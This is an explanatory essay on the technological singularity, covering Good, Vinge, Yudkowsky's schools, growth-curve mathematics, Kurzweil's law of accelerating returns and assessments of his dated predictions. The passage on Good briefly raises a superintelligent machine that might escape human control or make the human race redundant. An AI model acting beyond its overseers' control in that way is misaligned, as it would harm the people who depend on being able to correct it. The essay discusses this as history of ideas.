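# The Singularity, the Intelligence Explosion and Cognification: How Futurists Describe Technological Change and How Economists and Technologists Have Judged It

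## What people mean by the singularity

The technological singularity is a predicted period in which technology changes so fast that earlier ways of forecasting fail. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite in finite time. For example, 1/(10 − t) grows without bound as t approaches 10. Few people who apply the word to technology expect anything to become infinite. Some mean that technological progress is speeding up. Others mean that minds smarter than ours will make the future impossible to foresee, or that machines will design better machines in a runaway process. According to AISafety.info, an introductory website on artificial intelligence (AI) safety, writers have used the term inconsistently, and researchers who work on aligning AI with human intentions now seldom use it.

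### From von Neumann to Vinge

The earliest known use of "singularity" to describe technological change is second-hand. It appears in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's tribute to his friend, a founder of modern computing. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes it brought to human life, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Ulam paraphrased the conversation and did not date it. The tribute does not elaborate on the remark, which does not mention intelligent machines.

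I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, introduced the idea of an "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and an intelligence explosion would follow. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to do the designing from then on, so all later machines would descend from the first. People would need to invent nothing further, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

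A machine that beats everyone at chess and most people at office work doesn't meet the definition unless it also beats the best person at every other kind of thinking. Good nevertheless thought it more likely than not that someone would build a machine that met the definition within the twentieth century, probably around a very large artificial neural network. He put its value to the world at a "megakeynes", a million times the worth of the economist J. M. Keynes, but was unsure whether that value would be positive or negative, because the machine might also make the human race redundant.

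Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made the singularity into a dated forecast at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored in March 1993. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. To pin himself down he added a window: he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four ways to get there:

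- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- The link between people and computers becomes so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

The routes through computers, networks and interfaces all depend heavily on better hardware, and Vinge based his dates largely on the steady progress of hardware over the previous decades. He thought that amplifying human intelligence through networks and interfaces was very likely an easier route than building a mind from nothing.

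Vinge quoted Ulam's sentence but thought von Neumann still had normal progress in mind. "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity," he wrote. Without it, he expected only a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb. If he was wrong about the Singularity, he thought hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design of better hardware. He described the result as a golden age in which people owned very powerful machines, but none ever "woke up" and progress ended.

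### Accelerating change, event horizon, intelligence explosion

By 2007, people arguing about the singularity often meant different things by the word. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sorted them into schools in a post for MIRI (2007). He gave each school a modest "core claim" and a bolder "strong claim".

Accelerating change is the view that technological change speeds up further technological change, so anyone who expects the coming decades to bring roughly as much change as past decades did will underestimate it. The strong version holds that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, and that forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a technology will arrive.

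The event horizon view is named after the boundary of a black hole, past which an outside observer can see nothing. Yudkowsky attributed the view to Vinge. It holds that all progress so far has come from human brains, and that the future will differ in kind from the past once technology improves on those brains. The strong version holds that nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do without being at least as smart, so the future is absolutely unpredictable once such a mind exists.

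The intelligence explosion is Good's idea, and Yudkowsky counted himself among its advocates. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence can lead to more technology that raises it further. In the strong version, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. This process produces minds vastly more powerful than human ones before it reaches physical limits.

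Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone might forecast the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That person assumes that the future stays predictable after smarter minds appear, which the strong event horizon claim rules out. They also assume that those minds do not make chips improve any faster, which contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim.

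One core claim can also be true without another. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) pointed to a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which change accelerates without an intelligence explosion. In this model, computers run emulations of scanned human brains, so anyone with money for hardware can immediately have more skilled labour. The world economy then doubles in a matter of months, even though no mind in the model is smarter than an existing human.

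The "linear takeover" case in Sandberg's (2009) *An overview of models of technological singularity* shows how an event horizon could arise without acceleration. Human intelligence stays constant, while machine intelligence starts very low and rises by the same amount every year. People hardly notice the gains while the machines are far below them, but then the machines cross the narrow human range and keep going. People may then be unable to foresee the machines' decisions, even though progress has not sped up and no machine has redesigned itself.

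An intelligence explosion without an event horizon is harder to picture, but Yudkowsky's illustration of unpredictability helps. He wrote that to know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move, you must play at its level. A weaker player can't predict the moves but can still confidently predict that Deep Blue will beat an amateur. Similarly, if a machine improved itself far beyond human level in pursuit of a goal that its builders understood, they might foresee the outcome without foreseeing how the machine would reach it. This assumes that they would really understand the goal, which is uncertain.

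What counts as evidence depends on which meaning is intended. A chart of falling computer prices, or of inventions arriving at ever shorter intervals, is relevant to accelerating change. Sandberg judged that such historical data can probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion or a limit to prediction. He also listed nine meanings of the word, including some outside Yudkowsky's schools. One of them, nearly the opposite of what most readers would expect, is the moment when growth stops speeding up and starts to slow down.

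Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, argues that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up exponentially because each stage builds the tools for the next. He calls this the law of accelerating returns. John Smart, an American futurist, sees acceleration as a feature of the whole universe's development, with human technology as the latest stage. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, uses "cognification" to mean adding cheap machine intelligence to existing products and processes, as manufacturers once added electricity.

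Yudkowsky listed Kurzweil and Smart under accelerating change. Kelly's cognification fits none of the schools, because it is a claim about how widely machine intelligence spreads through the economy and doesn't require machines that improve themselves. A water pump with a chip that detects worn bearings is cognified, even though it cannot design another pump. Cognification could reach every factory and hospital without an intelligence explosion, which could itself begin in one laboratory while most pumps still had no machine intelligence.

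### Four growth curves

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth adds the same percentage, so the doubling time stays the same however large the quantity becomes. Dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives the approximate doubling time, so an economy doubles in about 35 years at 2 percent a year and in about ten years at 7 percent. Over 70 years, annual growth of 2 percent makes an economy four times as large, while 20 percent makes it more than 300,000 times as large.

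An exponential curve has no special point. Where it seems to bend sharply upwards depends on the chart's scale. Steady exponential growth therefore never produces a singularity in the mathematical sense, however fast it is.

In doubly exponential growth, the percentage rate grows exponentially, so doublings come closer together, but the quantity is still finite at every date. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises so strongly with the quantity's size that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Each kind of growth in the table starts at 1.

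| Step | Linear | Exponential | Doubly exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 128 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 32,768 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | about 2.1 billion | 6 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | about 9.2 billion billion | infinite |

The doubly exponential column doubles once in the first step, twice in the second, four times in the third, and so on. The hyperbolic column is 6/(6 − t), where t is the step number, and for most of the table it is the slowest. Its first doubling takes three steps, the next takes one and a half, and the one after that takes three quarters of a step. Since 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … adds up to 6, infinitely many doublings happen before step 6.

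A single equation covers several of these cases. Let X be the quantity, say the stock of knowledge, and X′ the speed at which it grows. Then X′ = gX^φ, where g is a positive constant and the exponent φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. With φ equal to 1, growth is exponential. With φ below 1, knowledge keeps growing but its percentage rate falls. With φ above 1, even slightly, X reaches infinity at a finite date. Sandberg relates an exercise by the roboticist Hans Moravec in which a percentage growth rate of 1 + log X makes growth doubly exponential, but squaring the logarithm produces a true singularity. A few decades of noisy data will seldom be enough to tell such similar formulas apart.

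World population is the best-known example of a hyperbola fitted to real data. In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot found that if population kept growing as it had for two millennia, it would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population was then doubling about every 30 years. The curve implied a doubling time of five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025, according to Shendruk's *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (2026). Growth slowed instead. Shendruk says population diverged from the curve in the 1990s, while Sandberg dates the divergence to as early as 1970. The world's population in the autumn of 2026 was about 8.3 billion, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026).

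Von Foerster probably did not expect his prediction to come true. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, reads the date as tongue-in-cheek and notes that the 1960 article itself suggested that social, biological or ecological limits would hold population down. Sandberg also does not take infinities in growth models literally. Newton's and Einstein's equations for gravity contain infinities too, and physicists treat them as the places where the equations stop applying. An infinity in a growth model likewise suggests that some factor outside the model will take over before the date arrives. The failed date is good evidence against extending a hyperbola to its end, but growth had still been speeding up for centuries beforehand.

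A long history of acceleration does not have to follow a hyperbola either. Hanson found that a few successive exponential curves fit estimates of world output over the past two million years better than a hyperbola does. The version Sandberg describes has three curves, corresponding roughly to hunting, farming and industry, with doubling times of 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years. (The last figure comes from the fitted curve; actual world output has never doubled that quickly.) The growth rate stays roughly constant within each era and jumps about a hundredfold between eras. Hanson estimated that if each era lasts for a similar number of doublings, the next jump will come sometime in the twenty-first century.

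## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that most long-range forecasters wrongly assume change will continue at the pace they have just lived through. He called this the "intuitive linear" view and blamed it partly on the shape of exponential curves, which look straight over a short stretch. He proposed the law of accelerating returns in its place.

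Kurzweil's favourite example is the human genome. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he recalled that in 1990 sceptical biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it and so expected the whole job to take a century or more. But if output doubles every year, a project that starts at that pace finishes in its fourteenth year. The genome project, planned for fifteen years, finished slightly early.

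The accelerating change that Kurzweil's law describes can begin without Good's ultraintelligent machine, but Kurzweil expects machines that redesign themselves to keep it going once unaided people are too slow.

### Feedback, S-curves and epochs

Kurzweil attributes the acceleration to two feedback loops. In the first, each advance provides tools that speed up the next. DNA gave biological evolution a way to record its experiments, which made later experiments faster. Engineers designed the first computers on paper, and engineers now use computers to work out the details of the next generation. In the second loop, people spend more on improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so the growth rate itself rises.

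In its most general form, the law is that "order" grows exponentially. Kurzweil (2004), in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, defined order as information that fits a purpose, such as survival for an organism or profit for a program that picks shares. A bigger file does not necessarily hold more order, and a simpler theory can hold more than a complicated one. The definition is reasonable, but order has no unit, so nobody can check whether it has doubled. Kurzweil's numbers all measure something else, such as computing speed per dollar or the time between milestones.

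In Kurzweil's account, long-run exponential growth is made up of a chain of S-curves, and no single technology grows exponentially for ever. Each "paradigm", meaning a particular way of solving a problem, grows slowly, then rapidly, then levels off as the method nears its limits. As it levels off, researchers and investors turn to alternatives, one of which starts a new S-curve. In the 1950s, for example, engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could no longer make them smaller and still hold a vacuum. Transistors, which already had a niche in portable radios, then replaced them.

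Kurzweil counted five paradigms in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to follow.

However, the mathematics of S-curves does not guarantee that a new paradigm will follow when an old one levels off. Computing has changed paradigms four times, which is a small sample. Airliners gained speed as jets replaced propellers, but apart from Concorde they have flown at about the same speed since the 1960s. A new paradigm needs a physical route to better performance and buyers who will pay for it. Computing has had both for a century, but that is evidence about computing more than about evolution in general.

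The 2005 book fits the law into a history of the universe in six epochs. In each, evolution uses the information-processing methods of the epoch before:

1. Physics and chemistry: atoms and molecules hold information in their structure.
2. Biology: DNA stores it.
3. Brains: animals store it in neural patterns.
4. Technology: people put it into hardware and software designs.
5. The merger of technology with human intelligence.
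6. "The universe wakes up": intelligence spreads out from Earth and reorganises matter and energy for computation.

Kurzweil places the start of the Singularity in the fifth of his six epochs. The first four summarise the past and the last two are forecasts, so the scheme presents his view without adding evidence for it.

### The equations

The essay includes a small model of computing. V is the computing speed that a fixed sum buys, W is the stock of knowledge about how to build computers, and t is time. The model starts with two assumptions:

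V = C₁W

W = C₂ × (the sum of V over all the time so far)

In words, computing speed is proportional to knowledge, and each calculation adds the same amount of knowledge. Together these give W′ = C₁C₂W, where W′ is the rate at which knowledge grows. This is the equation X′ = gX^φ from the previous section with φ = 1, so knowledge and computing speed both grow exponentially. Kurzweil calls this a "regular Moore's Law".

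His data showed the doubling time getting shorter, which the simple model cannot produce. He therefore added N, the amount spent on computation, and assumed that it grows exponentially at its own rate n. New knowledge now depends on how many machines are running as well as how fast each one is:

W′ = C₁C₂NW

The percentage growth rate of W is now C₁C₂N, which rises exponentially because N does. If k is the growth rate at the start and W₀ is the initial stock of knowledge, the solution is

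W = W₀ × e^[(k/n)(e^(nt) − 1)]

where e is about 2.718. An exponential sits inside the exponent of another, so growth is doubly exponential and the model has no mathematical singularity.

Kurzweil's printed solution contains a slip. He calls V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc × t))^(Cd × t) a double exponential, but raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so V grows as a constant raised to a multiple of t². Its growth rate therefore rises linearly, not exponentially. The equations he started from do give a double exponential, and neither version reaches infinity in finite time.

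Kurzweil's doubly exponential growth depends on his assumption that computing speed (V) is directly proportional to knowledge (W), written V = C₁W. He described this assumption as conservative, because independent innovations multiply one another's effects instead of adding to them. But if V were proportional to W raised to any power above 1, even 1.1, the same model would reach infinity at a finite date. If the power were below 1, so that each advance in knowledge brought a smaller proportional gain in speed, growth would settle into an ordinary exponential even with spending rising exponentially. Kurzweil gives no measurement to show that the power is exactly 1.

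It also depends on spending on computers, which can outgrow the economy for a long time but not forever. In this model, if N levels off, the growth rate stops rising and growth becomes exponential again.

### A century of cheaper computing

The best evidence for the law is a chart of 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. It plots the computing speed that $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. The points curve upwards on a scale where exponential growth would make a straight line. Kurzweil put the doubling time at three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year by 2001. The industry took ninety years to reach its first million instructions per second for $1,000, and by 2001 it was adding another million every day.

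He also fitted a double exponential formula to data on the machines and published it. The formula is 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11), and the table gives the values and doubling times it implies.

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | about 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2050 | about 4 × 10²⁶ | 8 months |

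The first three rows summarise history, and the last is an extrapolation. The measure also changes between them. From 2000 onwards Kurzweil counted the simpler calculations that a neural network needs, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones. This put the projected part of the curve about six years ahead of where the earlier measure would have put it.

To forecast when computers would match the human brain, Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity as 100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections each × 200 calculations a second, or 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. On his curve, $1,000 would buy that much computing power around 2023, and the capacity of all human brains together around 2049. He wasn't worried about a large error in the brain estimate, because an estimate a thousand times too low would delay the date by only about nine years, and one a million times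 too low by 17. The delays are short because a thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, and on his curve each doubling takes a year or less.

This is a good argument about hardware, but it doesn't carry over to software. Progress in software can depend on an idea no one has had yet, which can't be measured in calculations and won't necessarily arrive after ten more doublings.

The essay also describes similar trends in memory, communications, DNA sequencing and the number of computers on the internet, which make it less likely that the computing chart is a fluke. But nearly all of these trends involve technologies for handling information, the area where Kurzweil says the law "can be measured with remarkable precision". His claim that it "applies to all of technology" has much less evidence to support it.

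### Twenty thousand years of progress

The claim that people remember best from the essay is that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. It comes from a different trend, the "paradigm-shift rate", which Kurzweil says doubles every decade. Ten doublings make progress 1,024 times faster by 2100. If each decade gets credit for the rate it reaches at its end, the total is 20 + 40 + 80 and so on up to 10,240, or 20,460 years. Letting the rate rise smoothly gives about 14,800. The same end-of-decade method gives the twentieth century about 20 years of progress, the figure in the 2005 book. (The 2001 essay has 25.)

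The arithmetic roughly works, but it only restates the assumption that progress doubles every decade. Like order, a "year of progress" has no unit of measurement, so nobody in 2100 could check whether the century had brought 20,000 of them or 500.

The essay opens by promising readers $40 trillion. Kurzweil reasoned that share prices depend on expectations of future growth, and that investors expected growth to be linear. If everyone adopted his exponential view, he argued, prices should triple. The world's shares were then worth about $20 trillion, so their owners would together gain $40 trillion. In an imagined dialogue with a sceptical reader, Kurzweil added that he did not expect everyone to adopt his view at once. He expected it to spread over several years and keep lifting the market.

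The promise is partly a joke, but the reasoning behind it is serious and has a flaw. As an example of linear thinking, Kurzweil cited official pension projections that assumed growth of 3.5 percent a year for fifty years. But that is already exponential growth, and it would make an economy more than five times as large. Kurzweil wanted forecasters to assume that the growth rate itself would rise, and he wrote that the underlying rate would keep doubling about every decade. Starting from 3.5 percent in 2000, that would have meant about 14 percent by 2020, and actual growth came nowhere near that. The tripling of share prices also depends on existing companies capturing the gains, but much of the profit from a new technology may go to firms that don't exist yet, or to customers as lower prices.

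Kurzweil's evidence from the economy covered only a few years. US output per worker had grown by 1.6 percent a year until 1994 and by 2.4 percent a year after that, and growth reached 5.3 percent in one quarter of 2000. He argued that even these figures were too low because official statistics missed improvements in quality. That is a fair complaint, but correcting for it raises the level of growth without showing that growth is accelerating. In one of the essay's headings, he wrote that the economy's doubly exponential growth in the 1990s "was not a bubble". In his 2005 book, he did call the rise in share prices between 1997 and 2000 a bubble, well beyond what even exponential growth could justify. He said that internet use had grown smoothly throughout and only the valuations had been wrong.

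### The milestone plot

To show that acceleration is older than computers, Kurzweil's 2005 book plots milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. One axis shows how long ago each milestone happened, and the other shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten. The points fall close to a straight line, with the interval shrinking from two billion years between the first life and the first complex cells to fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

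Kurzweil picked the milestones himself, so his choices could have shaped the trend. To address this, he combined fifteen lists from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The line on the graph got thicker but kept its direction. The physicist Theodore Modis then merged the lists into 28 "canonical milestones", which showed the same pattern.

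Modis interprets the milestones differently from Kurzweil. He considers the choice of milestones subjective and holds that the data fit a logistic curve, the standard mathematical S-curve, in which change is fastest halfway up and then slows. The two interpretations are hard to tell apart from early data. At 1 percent of its ceiling, a logistic curve still has 99 percent of its initial percentage growth rate, and at 10 percent of its ceiling it still has 90 percent. Both men would therefore expect a long record of acceleration, but they disagree about what comes next.

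Kurzweil answers the charge of selection by pointing to the variety of the lists, and he answers the logistic-curve objection with the chain of S-curves. The variety helps less than it seems to, partly because two of the fifteen lists are Modis's own. More importantly, modern humans compiled all of them, and they know more about recent events and care more about their own ancestors. Kurzweil's list, for example, includes the first apes and the first upright walkers but no landmark in the history of beetles. Adding more compilers who share this bias won't remove it. Selection can't account for the whole pattern, though, because life did consist only of microbes for a very long time.

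The chain of S-curves is a better answer, but it must still reach a limit. Bess, in *Appendix L*, objects that projecting exponential trends indefinitely into real history leads to paradoxes, because enough doublings will overwhelm any physical system. Kurzweil agrees that rabbits in a new habitat run out of food, but argues that technological evolution draws on resources that are "relatively unbounded", namely its own growing order and the variety of the world around it. He accepts, as Bess does, that the doublings must end, because matter and energy can support only so much computation. Although Bess gives no date for this limit, Kurzweil expects it to matter only in a couple of centuries.

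### Is the singularity always near?

Another problem with the straight line came up in a 2006 exchange with Kevin Kelly. At both ends of the plot, the wait after a milestone is very roughly half the time between that milestone and the present. If that pattern continued, the waits would shrink to a year, a day and a second, and there would be infinitely many milestones before today. This growth is hyperbolic rather than exponential, and it becomes infinite on whatever date the chart-maker counts back from, so a chart made in 1900 with milestones chosen in the same way would have shown it becoming infinite in 1900.

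Kelly's essay, *The Singularity Is Always Near*, cited a version of the plot in which the writer Kevin Drum had extended the line. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called the extension "utterly invalid". He wrote that a trend line can be extended only if time is plotted on an ordinary scale and new paradigms are available to keep the growth going. The milestone plot, he said, was meant to show only that there had been acceleration. He is right, so the plot cannot help to date the Singularity.

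Kelly's main argument was that exponential curves have no special point, so the singularity always seems to be just ahead and never arrives. Kurzweil agreed that the curve is smooth and looks the same everywhere, but replied that he never meant the Singularity to be a point of infinity. His metaphor was a black hole's event horizon, where densities are still finite. His later book *The Singularity is Nearer* repeats that exponential growth does not imply infinity. He also thinks people can say meaningful things about life beyond the horizon, so he does not hold the strong event horizon view that Yudkowsky described.

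Kurzweil used the early internet to explain how smooth growth can still bring abrupt change once it crosses a threshold that matters to people. Only a few thousand scientists cared when the network grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000 in three years. The world changed ten years later, when the network grew from 10 million computers to 80 million along a curve of the same shape.

Treating the Singularity as a threshold answers Kelly, but it means that no one can locate the Singularity from the shape of the curve. Kurzweil has to locate it separately, and he places it where machines match and then pass human intelligence. His case then depends on whether and when cheap hardware will come with the right software.

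### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* against Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarizes their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. That software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from copying a brain, or from building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely by 2045.

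They saw no sign of the great acceleration in neuroscience that understanding the brain would require. Science moves irregularly, through discoveries that nobody can schedule. It is also slowed by what they called a "complexity brake", because the more researchers learn about a system, the more complicated the next level turns out to be. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that understanding the brain's structure was "getting harder as we learn more". Copying a brain faced the same problem, because a scan shows where the parts are but not how they behave. Similarly, they argued, nobody could simulate a bird's flight from a diagram of its anatomy alone. They also judged that AI research, which tries to build intelligence from scratch, was far from its goal and not improving exponentially.

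AI Impacts, a research group, found too little support in Allen and Greaves's article to settle the matter. Slow progress and a long way to go do not show that a field will miss a particular date. Allen and Greaves would have needed some measure of how fast brain science and AI were advancing to show that, but they argued from general impressions.

In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen seemed not to have read the 2005 book, since he cited only the 2001 essay and did not answer the book's arguments. One of those arguments, which Kurzweil had also put to Kelly, is that the genome contains the brain's design but holds only about 30 to 100 million bytes of information once repetition is removed. Kurzweil concluded that the design must be about a billion times simpler than the finished brain, which grows by applying the same instructions repeatedly, with considerable randomness.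 By this reasoning, Allen and Greaves had mistaken the brain's large amount of detail for complexity in its design.

The genome argument shows that a fairly short recipe for a brain exists, but not that anyone can interpret it. A genome works only inside a living cell, and a short program can be extremely hard to understand from its code.

In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) denied that building intelligence requires understanding it, arguing that people can scan, model and simulate systems they don't understand. The bird-flight objection still holds for brains, because simulating one requires knowing how its parts behave. But Cannon's general claim about building intelligence has held up better than either side's main argument.

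Progress in AI since then has come mostly from the approach that Allen and Greaves considered least promising. Engineers train large neural networks on enormous amounts of text and other data. The networks borrow only loosely from biology, and the engineers can't fully explain how they work. Such systems now program and do mathematics at an expert level. The complexity brake may well describe neuroscience, which still has no complete working model of the human brain, but it did not hold back AI, because progress in AI did not depend on having one.

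Kurzweil was more accurate about the outcome than about the method. He had called reverse-engineering the brain the "most compelling scenario" for obtaining the software, and in 2005 he expected a detailed understanding of all the brain's regions within two decades, which has not happened. But he never said it was the only route. In 2006 he described it as something like a proof that the software could exist. In the 2001 essay he also proposed training massive neural networks to understand language and then having them read all the world's literature, which is fairly close to how today's language models came about.

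### From cheaper computing to intelligence and welfare

Cheap computing helped make those networks practical, so the trend Kurzweil charted did matter for AI. For the twentieth century, that trend is also the best-supported part of his law. The price of a calculation fell enormously over about a hundred years, through several changes of technology, and for much of that time the decline accelerated.

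The law does not specify how much intelligence a given amount of computation produces. Kurzweil wrote that enough hardware is necessary for human-level intelligence but not sufficient. His table on speech-recognition software illustrates the problem. Between 1985 and 2000, the price fell by a factor of 100, from $5,000 to $50, and the vocabulary grew by the same factor, from 1,000 words to 100,000. Accuracy went from "poor" to "fair" to "good", which cannot be expressed as a factor. A chart of computing costs could be equally steep whether machines were becoming a thousand times more capable or only slightly better at dictation.

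It is even harder to infer gains in welfare from gains in computing. Families benefit when calculation gets cheaper, but it is a small part of what they buy. On Kurzweil's curve, a thousand dollars in 1900 bought enough computing power for one calculation every 28 hours. Computing has become far cheaper since, but a haircut still takes about as long as it did then.

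## How the dated predictions have turned out

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil made hundreds of predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Those for 2009 and 2019 can now be checked. The results are evidence about accelerating change and Kurzweil's skill as a forecaster, but they provide little evidence about an intelligence explosion, because his predictions for those years did not depend on machines redesigning themselves.

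### The predictions for 2009 and 2019

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 and graded 115 correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. He called a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a year or two. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he had also graded the book on a count of 108 predictions, with 89 correct and 13 essentially correct.

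Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, had other people judge Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), he split them into 172 statements, which nine volunteers rated in random order on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group, on Youtopia, a website that awarded volunteers points for good deeds, chose which statements to rate.

In a companion post on his method, Armstrong explains that he allowed Kurzweil two extra years, until 2011, and did not penalise trivial predictions. But he told the volunteers not to give vague wording the benefit of the doubt. A prediction counted only if someone in 1999 could have understood it and profited from it.

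In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, with 105 statements and 34 volunteers. The volunteers' percentages in the table are shares of all their ratings.

| Assessor | Year predicted | Statements | True or mostly true | Undecided or partly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
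| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 65% |

Much of the disagreement over Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 is about what the words meant. He had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He graded this correct, pointing to music players clipped to blouses, phones in shirt pockets and a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. "False" is the better grade, because a phone in a pocket is not embedded in the clothing, and few readers in 1999 would have read the prediction that way.

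Kurzweil predicted a supercomputer capable of 20 petaflops (20 million billion calculations a second) by 2009. IBM was building one but planned to start it in 2012, so the prediction missed its date even with Armstrong's two extra years. Still, being three years out is respectable for a forecast made a decade ahead. Kurzweil argued that he had made his predictions by decade, and that his critics thought him wrong by decades or centuries. That is a fair defence of his general outlook, but the prediction still missed its date.

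He also had clear successes. In a book he wrote in the 1980s, he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did so in 1997.

The percentages also depend on how the assessor divides the text. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, which gives a score of 50 percent even though the interesting part of the prediction failed. Several predictions may also depend on the same trend, so one good or bad guess about computer chips counts many times.

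Nobody has graded a rival forecaster on the same questions, so there is no benchmark for a good score. Armstrong thought even a score of 30 percent was much better than chance, because the predictions were so specific. He called Kurzweil an "acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

Five of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 were judged false by every volunteer who rated them. They concerned three-dimensional phone calls and convincing virtual touch, which he expected to be routine. One of the best-scoring predictions, which was far from obvious in 1999, was that people would protect their privacy with near-unbreakable encryption while databases stored almost every move they made.

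A commenter on Armstrong's results noticed that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but done much better on software. Speech recognition and live translation arrived late, while carbon-nanotube chips did not arrive at all. In a 2002 talk, *Where will technology lead us?*, Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 computers would "disappear" into glasses and clothing. He also expected that within ten years, medicine would be adding more than a year to human lifespans every year. In July 2026 he gave 2032, then six years away, as the date for a similar milestone, "longevity escape velocity", as Gefen reports in *'By 2032, we will defeat aging'* (2026).

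Even computing has fallen behind Kurzweil's formula. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) puts the inflation-adjusted gain in computing power per dollar since 2005 at about 11,200 times. His 2001 formula implies a gain of roughly 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023. Computing power per dollar has therefore doubled about every 16 months, compared with about every 12 months in the formula. That is still very fast exponential growth, but it counts against the claim that the growth rate itself keeps rising.

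### Human-level AI by 2029

Kurzweil's best-known prediction is that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In 2002 Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor put up $20,000 on the outcome, which will go to a foundation the winner chooses. They negotiated elaborate rules, so a chatbot that fools people in casual conversation does not settle the bet.

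Kurzweil has already allowed for being a few years late. In a film he made, a computer character fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He accepted that Kapor would win the bet in that case, but argued that his vision would still be "essentially correct".

The cover of *The Singularity is Nearer* restates the prediction as human-level intelligence by 2029, which is a different milestone from passing a Turing test. A machine might do most mental work better than people and still fail the test because its answers are too good. In September 2026, Kurzweil still held to 2029, according to the Hungarian site ma.hu.

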